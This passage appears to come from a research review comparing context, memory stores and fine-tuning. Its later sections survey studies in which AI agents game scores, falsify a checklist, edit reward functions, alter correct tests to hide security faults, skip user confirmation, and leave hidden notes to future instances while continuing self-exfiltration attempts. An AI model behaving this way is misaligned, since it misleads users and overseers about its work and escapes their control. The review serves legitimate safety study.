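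Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either put whole training sets into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them (trained it further on a small dataset). Most of the facts used invented words, so pretraining could not supply the answers. In a third method, the model read the training material in its context, wrote out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and was then fine-tuned on these along with the original material.

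| Question | Ordinary fine-tuning | Facts in context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from a description | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Similarly high |
| Reverse a comparison ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | Weakest | Better | Better still |
| Combine two statements into a conclusion | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Infer facts about a category from its parent category alone | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

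On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to pick names that had appeared as answers during training. The added inferences fixed this, even though all of them were already implicit in the training set. Context therefore seems to have an advantage because it makes facts easier for the model to use, and training can match it if someone first uses computing power to spell out what follows from those facts.

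The experiments used one model, released in 2024, and the invented words may have made some tasks harder. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents into the context because the model suffered interference as the context grew.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that training a fact into a model's weights teaches the model to retrieve it only for the form of request used in that training. The paper traces this to an internal state that depends on the form of the request. Changing that state during training changed how the model could retrieve the fact later.

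Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint from a small company, give a formula that separates holding information from being able to use it. They measure a memory, whether context or fine-tuned weights, by how many bits it saves when the model predicts an answer. Giving the right answer a probability of $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The expected saving is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{dec}$$

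$I(Q;Z)$ is the information that the memory $Z$ holds about the answer $Q$. The next term, prior repair, measures how far the model's predictions without the memory, $p_0$, are from the true frequencies of the answers, $P_Q$. The decoding loss, dec, is how much worse the model predicts than the memory would allow.

Suppose a customer's office is equally likely to be in any of eight cities. Without a memory, a model gives each city a probability of 1/16 and spreads the other half over other places, so its log loss on the right answer is 4 bits. A note naming the city can save 3 bits by identifying which of the eight it is, and 1 more by correcting the probability the model gave to other places. If the model reads the note but gives the right city a probability of only 1/2, its loss is 1 bit, so the note has saved 3 bits and 1 is lost in decoding. A fine-tuned model might store the city just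 as well but give it a probability of only 1/8 when someone words the question unusually. Its loss is then 3 bits, so training has saved 1 bit and 3 are lost in decoding. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", looks like a loss of this kind.

The formula also limits what fine-tuning can add. If all the data fit in the context, a fine-tuned version can beat the context by at most the context's own decoding loss, which can be large. Chlon and Huang estimate it at 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token or more for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

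With enough data, training tends to be more accurate than long contexts on simple tasks. Bertsch and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually reached the highest accuracy when it used far more examples than the context could hold. LoRA, which takes less compute, keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + AB$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shared dimension of $A$ and $B$ is eight, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. On most of the datasets, LoRA never overtook long contexts, even with extra examples.

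Fine-tuning also costs more at the start than putting examples in the context, but much less per request. A thousand bank examples take up about 27,400 tokens, so 10,000 requests include 274 million tokens of examples in total. Software can process the examples once and store the result, but the model still has to attend to them for each new token. Serving a separate fine-tuned model for every task can cancel the saving from fine-tuning.

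### What goes wrong with long contexts and stores

Models often use long contexts poorly even when the text fits. According to *The Memory Problem*, an essay in the AI Central newsletter, 11 of the 12 models tested on the NoLiMa benchmark performed less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did with short contexts. Those models are older than the strongest models of 2026. Du attributes the general problem to models having to spread their attention over everything in the context.

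Irrelevant material in the context can also make predictions worse. Chlon and Huang tested a network that predicts which points in space an object fills. One patch of data showing a feature cut the loss in predicting that feature from 4.99 bits to 0.05, while eight patches that didn't show it raised the loss to 9.06. Adding the useful patch to those eight lowered it to 0.02, so the increase came from the missing evidence and not from length alone.

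A memory store avoids some of this by putting only selected text into the context, but the selection can go wrong too. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and repeatedly summarises its history. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one summary but be gone by the third. Keeping a complete record can also hurt performance when facts change. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which an agent that only added entries scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

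A model may not act on a fact even when it can recall it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 memory systems on conversations containing 1,000 user preferences. For each preference, they asked a direct question to test recall and, in a separate session, set a task where the preference should have affected the answer. In one example, a user mentions a peanut allergy in an email that the assistant is polishing, and the assistant later recommends a Thai dish with crushed peanuts. The table averages over preferences that users stated outright, mentioned in passing or only implied.

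| System | Preferences recalled | Recalled preferences acted on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history in context | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, whole history in context | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history in context | 79% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history in context | 76% | About two-thirds |

Each history was about 30,000 tokens long, so it fitted easily into every model's context. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, helped GPT-4o-mini more by putting preferences in a form the model could use than by giving it access to them.

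Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but the model did not act on it. Putting the original conversation into the context fixed 31%, so in those cases the search had missed the entry. Replacing the conversation with a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. The remaining 16% still failed. Models acted least often on health preferences.

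Some preferences contradicted what the model would expect from a user's background. GPT-4o-mini acted on these less often than on stereotypical ones when it had to read the whole history, but more often when it used memory systems. A retrieved note can therefore override an expectation in the weights. The experiment used invented users and did not train any preferences into weights, so it doesn't show that training would have closed the gap.

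Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on earlier sessions, the task completion rate fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an active memory with a long context alone.

### Moving the context into the weights

Several methods turn what a model has read into a change of weights. Context distillation trains a model that lacks a document to answer as the original model does with the document in view. In its basic form it minimises

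$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid D, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the document, $x$ is a question, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The new weights have to hold whatever the answers take from the document. Chlon and Huang prove a lower limit on this storage. In the example of the eight cities, reproducing perfect answers about 1,000 unrelated customers would take at least 3,000 bits.

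AI Central describes InfiniteICL, a 2025 method in which the model writes questions and answers about parts of a long text, keeps some of them and uses those to train a LoRA add-on. At the highest compression, it kept over 62% of the accuracy the model had with the full context. The inferences that Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues added serve the same purpose, because they also train the weights on what the model could work out while reading.

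Test-time training trains the model to predict the next token of the text it is reading, without using questions. A version that Nvidia published in January 2026 answers at the same speed however long the text is. At two million tokens, it was 35 times faster than full attention.

Fast weights change while the model is in use, alongside weights that change more slowly. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Nested Learning, a design in which parts of the network update at different rates. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts capture stable patterns, and deep layers stay mostly fixed. Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results do not solve forgetting.

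| Method | What changes | When | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Temporary values computed from the text | As the model reads | Until the software clears the context |
| Memory store | Text outside the model | When the model or software writes | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Distillation into a LoRA add-on | A small set of added weights | After reading, in a short training run | As long as the software keeps the add-on |
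| Test-time training | Weights inside the model | While reading | As long as the software keeps the updated copy |
| Nested Learning | Several sets of weights, at different rates | During use | Briefly in fast parts, longer in slow ones |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Some or all of the main weights | In a separate training run | Until later training overwrites it |

Once the software keeps the updated weights, the model is no longer frozen, and evaluators have to know which copy of it they tested.

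### Do context and notes suffice for continual learning?

Continual learning means building on past knowledge during use without losing it. Ordinary weight updates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces the recent dispute to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him.

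Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for a large group of AI systems as capable as geniuses. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, though a little weaker and shorter-lived. He compared reading a million tokens to days of human learning, and called longer contexts an engineering problem. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning for a single model and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

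Amodei's example was programming, where a model can read a codebase into its context and gain knowledge that an employee might take six months to pick up. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete external memory, and that few other jobs have one. His video editors learn his taste and his audience's over months, and much of what they learn is not in any document. How far context can replace on-the-job training therefore depends partly on how much of the job's knowledge is written down. An agent could add to that record by taking good notes, but only about what it noticed.

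Context capacity may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads a million words in about eight days and 15 million in six working months. AI Central notes that Meta advertised a context of ten million tokens for Llama 4. It is less certain that a model can use that much text, because accuracy on NoLiMa fell substantially at 32,000 tokens. Amodei suggested that such losses may arise when developers train models on shorter contexts than they offer to users.

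In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel treats that remark as evidence against the optimists. He argues that if skill at short tasks does not carry over to long ones, training on millions of repeatable tasks may not prepare a model to run a business or win an election, which nobody can attempt thousands of times. He adds that a growing cache of context cannot serve as the memory of everything a model learns from all its users, and that people generalise better because they compress what they learn.

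His strongest argument against memory stores is the one about many users, since these stores usually keep each customer's notes separate. The argument about compression has weaker support. In experiments by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, a fine-tuned model generalised worse than the same model given the facts in its context, and it did better only when it was also fine-tuned on inferences drawn in context.

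Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also argue for learning in the weights. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they said that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The two founded a company to build agents that learn this way, and Anthropic sells models of the kind Amodei was defending.

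*CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from supplied documents, supports part of each position. It presents context as a way to specialise a model immediately, without the cost of fine-tuning or the risk of forgetting, but treats current models' ability to learn from context as a bottleneck. It also notes that the documents supply only new knowledge, and the model has to bring the reasoning needed to use it.

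### What "frozen" means for a model with notes

A memory store can reproduce the lasting effects of weight updates much better for facts and instructions than for skills. As the store changes, the model's effective policy can change even though its weights stay frozen.

| Property of a weight update | Does a memory store reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| It changes later behaviour | Yes, if the software retrieves the entry and the model acts on it |
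| It outlasts the session | Yes, until someone changes or deletes the entry |
| It adds facts that pretraining did not contain | Yes, and the model often reasons with them more flexibly |
| It takes effect without a search | No, unless the software always loads the entry |
| It takes up no room in the context | No |
| It improves skills, such as using many examples | Only as far as the right text can bring out abilities that the weights already support |
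| It can combine lessons from many users | Only if they share a store, with the privacy risks that brings |
| It can overwrite unrelated knowledge | Not in the weights, though entries can contradict or crowd out one another |

Goodhart's case for static weights is that a system that worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. A frozen model with a memory store already behaves differently for different users, but its developers keep one advantage because they can empty the store and recover the original model exactly.

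## What unintended behaviour has appeared when models reread their own outputs?

Models have gamed their scores, skipped safety checks and hidden software faults after rereading text they wrote earlier. Researchers found this by emptying a frozen model's memory store, or clearing its context, and seeing how its behaviour changed.

Some of these cases show only that a model's earlier outputs can affect its later ones. In others, a feedback loop selects for the behaviour because outputs that score well shape the next attempt. A case is evidence that a model has an aim extending beyond the current session only if the model wrote the text in order to influence a later session.

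### Scores that rise while quality does not

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It is best known from training, where weight updates reinforce the behaviour. In-context reward hacking happens without weight updates, when a model reads feedback on its earlier attempts and adapts the next one to that feedback, whether or not the result is better.

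Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both the author and the judge of an essay. They ran this loop five times for each essay:

1. The judge reads the essay and a scoring guide, then writes comments and gives scores out of 10.
2. The author, which is the same model under different instructions, reads the comments and scores and rewrites the essay.
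3. The new version replaces the old one.

The 23 starting essays were written by people for college applications. Three human annotators scored each version with the same guide, and no annotator saw two versions from the same chain of revisions. When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions went up.

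Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots, so the revisions drift towards text that both misjudge. In one of their controls, a separate copy of the judge scored each essay without access to the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If a fixed blind spot in GPT-3.5 had caused the inflation, this copy should have overrated the essays too. The inflation seems to depend on the history that the author and judge share. When one of them was given three earlier rounds and the other was given one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

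Another group, led by Alexander Pan, found a related side effect. When a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. Both loops favour whatever raises the score, but they run within one session and give no evidence that the model has an aim beyond that session.

### Retrying until the model cheats

Rereading its own outputs can also lead a model to a form of cheating that it almost never tries on a first attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used a loop like Reflexion's, but kept the earlier attempts in the context along with the reflections. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely show research tasks as completed.

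In one published example, from a similar checklist task, the model first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. Its reflection contained a plan to deceive the user, and on the second attempt it claimed that every item was complete. (The researchers had already trained this copy on two milder forms of gaming, but the results below come from models without that training.)

GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The true rate for single attempts is probably below 0.03%, and even at 0.03%, ten independent attempts would lead to an edit in only about 0.3% of runs. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the rate for the more capable models rose as high as 97%.

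These rates do not show how often a model would choose cheating over an honest solution, because no honest solution could earn a high reward. The loop repeatedly prompted the model to improve until the model cheated or ran out of attempts, which selected for cheating. The model planned for its next attempt because the software prompted it to. Reflection alone never led a model to edit its own reward function, the most serious form of gaming in the set.

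McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from a loop in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts and tries again. This moved the strategies found in the loop from the context into the weights. In two of three training runs, the resulting model edited its reward function on a first attempt, without any reflection, though very rarely. Models trained on successes from single attempts never did so. The experiments were small.

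Newer models still adapt to faulty feedback. *COBALT* (2026) tested recent models on programming tasks in which some of the tests were wrong. The models could not change the tests, but they often changed their code to pass them. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly optimise code. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms, the agents raised a proxy test score without improving results on the real task. These figures cover the whole process, so they do not show how much rereading contributed.

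### Ratings that become shortcuts

When a memory store keeps past ratings, a feedback loop can continue from one session to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent stored its past interactions and their ratings, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

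In this case a feedback loop selected for the behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism: the agent stores interactions that received good feedback, and the software later retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. The agent only has to imitate interactions recorded as successful, so it need not care about future ratings. The example comes from one simulation with ten test requests, so it shows that such a jump can happen but not how often.

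Shao and colleagues also ran a larger test with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote histories of actions and ratings and gave them to seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60% of cases, the models took the action that had earned high ratings even though it harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a model reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer, so the histories clearly caused the behaviour. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test measures how models respond to such records, not how often agents would produce them.

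Telling the models that the memories were only for reference and that they must decide independently lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Harmless sessions, harmful notes

A memory store can cause harm without any ratings. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents complete harmless tasks and write notes about them, then tested the agents on different tasks in fresh sessions. In one experiment, an agent asked for confirmation during a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. Later, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should have checked with the user before acting.

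In a second experiment, the agent repaired ten outdated software tests, which was right because the code was correct. It then met 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem.

The table shows how often, in percent, each Claude model acted without checking in 100 everyday scenarios, and how often it changed a correct test so that the test no longer caught the fault. The models had either no memory, the full transcript of their earlier sessions, or a note they had written about those sessions.

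| Model | Acted without checking: no memory | Transcript | Own note | Hid the fault: no memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1 | 34 | 79 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(Fable 5's figures for hiding faults are low partly because a safety filter ended many of its sessions, and the researchers counted those as safe.)

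Liang and colleagues separate two ways in which a memory can mislead. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which a lesson from the original session $H$ is justified, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the wording of the memory $m$ covers. The agent overgeneralises when writing if the note covers too much:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

Suppose the agent then acts wrongly in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, the scope of the session. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the scope of the note, the error comes from the note. If $x$ is outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ too, the agent has applied the note more broadly than it was written. A transcript records the session, so its scope equals $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, and any harm it causes comes from how the agent reads it.

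Suppose a user lets an agent delete scratch files without confirmation, and the agent should ask for confirmation in 30% of its later tasks. If the agent writes the note "Skip confirmation when deleting scratch files" and follows it literally, the note causes no harm. If it writes only "Skip confirmation" and follows that literally, it will make an error in that 30% of tasks.

Both routes occurred. A model rated 599 of the notes for scope and judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. But notes in the three narrowest of five categories still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest category. Checking the wording of notes would therefore miss much of the risk.

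Notes made models worse at evaluating work as well as more reckless. After a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, the resulting notes led Sonnet 4.6 to miss 29.3% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22.0%. After a user complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, the notes led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Notes from the test repairs also affected results on ImpossibleBench, a set of 348 programming problems whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with notes, while Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 points and Fable 5's by 1. Part of the increase for Opus 4.8 came from finishing more often, because runs that hit the message limit counted as honest. Among finished runs, its cheating rate rose from 60% to 95%, which implies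 that it finished about half its runs without notes and over three quarters with them. Fable 5's rate among finished runs rose from 22% to 34%.

GPT-5.6 behaved similarly in the test-repair experiment. It hid the fault in 36% of cases without memory and 96% with notes.

These experiments establish that an agent's memory can cause harm in later tasks, and their controls are unusually good, since the same tasks ran with and without the memory. They involve no selection, because nothing rewarded the agents for the later harm. They also cannot show whether the agents had aims beyond the session, because the agents had been told to keep notes to help the user in future and had no memory tool during the later tasks.

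When the user had said "you should prioritize speed here", a judge model classified 77% to 99% of each model's notes as recording a lasting goal. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the goal to that one task. In most notes, the agent thus turned a passing instruction into a goal for every later session, though it still attributed the goal to the user. Ding and colleagues warn that skills can cause the same problem when an agent reuses a procedure that worked once in a situation it no longer fits.

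The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. The researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly one company's models. The rates for hiding faults come from 600 test sessions per model but only six notes. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of faults after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, which suggests that the wording of a few notes strongly affected the rates.

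### Does the risk grow with the store?

A rise in an agent's failures over time may come from changes in its work rather than from its memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent on a real Enron mailbox covering the 20 months before the company's collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information accumulated as the agent's memory grew, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

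To remove this effect, the researchers saved a copy of the memory store after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 test requests. The agent could read the store during a test but not add to it. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same agent failed with memory but not without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

Violation rates usually rose as the memory store grew. In simulated office work for a medical practice and a university, memory systems that search widely through old entries reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a system that keeps only recent entries stayed at around 10% to 20%. Shuffling the interactions changed the results for some systems, but the overall trend remained, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

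These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the test requests from cases where at least one system had already failed. The measure also counts answers that memory made worse but not those it improved.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested coding agents whose memory consists of text files. Each agent had earlier saved a note describing a routine that risked exposing passwords. The researchers kept this note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Agents running Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on two platforms exposed passwords more often as the unrelated text grew. Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Haiku 4.5 the largest, and no agent pointed out the problem.

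Shao and colleagues also tested an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that had distilled strategies from three rounds of programming problems. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% for the same model without them. The share of requests on which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison doesn't show whether the change came from what the strategies said or simply from having more text in the context. The instruction to treat memories as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

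*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which a true memory about a user made a harmful request seem legitimate, and in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when the software retrieved them together. Inspecting memory entries one at a time may not catch such problems.

### Notes to later instances

There is little evidence that models have written to their successors for their own purposes. The main case comes from the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. As quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, Apollo found instances of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" and taking other steps to undermine its developers' intentions.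 Apollo judged that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. It advised against deploying that version, according to Fortune (2025).

Apollo's system prompts invited the relevant kinds of reasoning. Its summary mentions hidden notes but gives no rate for them, with either those prompts or neutral ones, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the prompts produced. A press report, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude*, adds that the early version had a bug, which Anthropic says it has fixed. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for not rehiring Apollo to test the final model.

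Of the cases here, this one looks most like a model pursuing a goal beyond the current session. Hiding a message for a future instance makes sense only if the model expects that instance to read it. But the model could have adopted the goal from the prompt as part of a role, and planned for a later session without caring what happened there. It could also have been imitating its training text. In another passage of the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of that research.

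Willison also quotes a finding that once Opus 4 believed an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers was under way, it generally continued the attempt. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. If that is right, one session could start a plan because a prompt suggested it, and later sessions could continue it because they treat the text in front of them as instructions. Together, the sessions could then pursue a long-term result that none of them values.

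Reading is easier to establish than unprompted writing, because researchers can place a note in the context and observe what the model does. As of October 2026, no developer or evaluator appears to have published how often models write hidden notes under neutral instructions. This is consistent with Salem and colleagues' view that models do not yet use implicit memory spontaneously.

### Erased, swapped and unread memory

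Three controls would help tell the explanations apart. Erasing the memory before the later session shows whether the memory caused the behaviour. Swapping it for another model's memory, or for one from a different task, shows whether the effect depends on what this model wrote. Telling the model beforehand that nobody will read the note shows whether it writes for a reader.

Most of the studies had some form of the erasure control, but their other comparisons varied.

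| Study | Comparison without memory | Comparison with different text |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A judge that had not seen the conversation | Histories of different lengths for author and judge |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Single attempts | None |
| Shao and colleagues | The same model with no stored experience | Histories that the researchers wrote |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | The same requests with no store | Shuffled interactions; varying amounts of unrelated notes |
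| Liang and colleagues | The same tasks with no memory | Transcripts of the sessions that the notes described |

None of these studies appears to have swapped notes between models. The CAMG-RL training experiments, described earlier, substituted files from another task, but they measured task success, not harmful behaviour.

Swapping notes between models would be especially useful for interpreting Liang and colleagues' results. With its own notes, Fable 5 acted without checking in 5% of scenarios, compared with 79% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 might write more careful notes, or it might treat notes more cautiously when it reads them. If Sonnet 4.6 read Fable 5's notes, a fall in its rate to near 5% would point to the writing, while a rate still near 79% would point to the reading. The transcripts offer a partial answer because they contain no summary by the model, and Fable 5 still acted without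 checking far less often (3% compared with 34%).

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) takes a related approach to errors that build up over an agent's lifetime. It tracks how the agent's memory declines and uses counterfactual comparisons to trace failures to the parts of the system that caused them.

Of the three controls, only the unread control acts on the writer, so it is the most relevant to hidden notes. None of the studies appears to have used it. As in the earlier design for a memory-store test, a model under this control should stop writing notes meant for a reader but continue writing notes out of habit.

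The result is easy to misread if the model was told to leave helpful notes, because an obedient model would also stop writing notes that could help nobody. Testers would need to run the comparison without that instruction, using both a neutral prompt and one that invites scheming. The model might also doubt the announcement. Testers could check for this by deleting the files in several earlier sessions and recording the deletions in the model's context, so that it has evidence beyond the testers' word.
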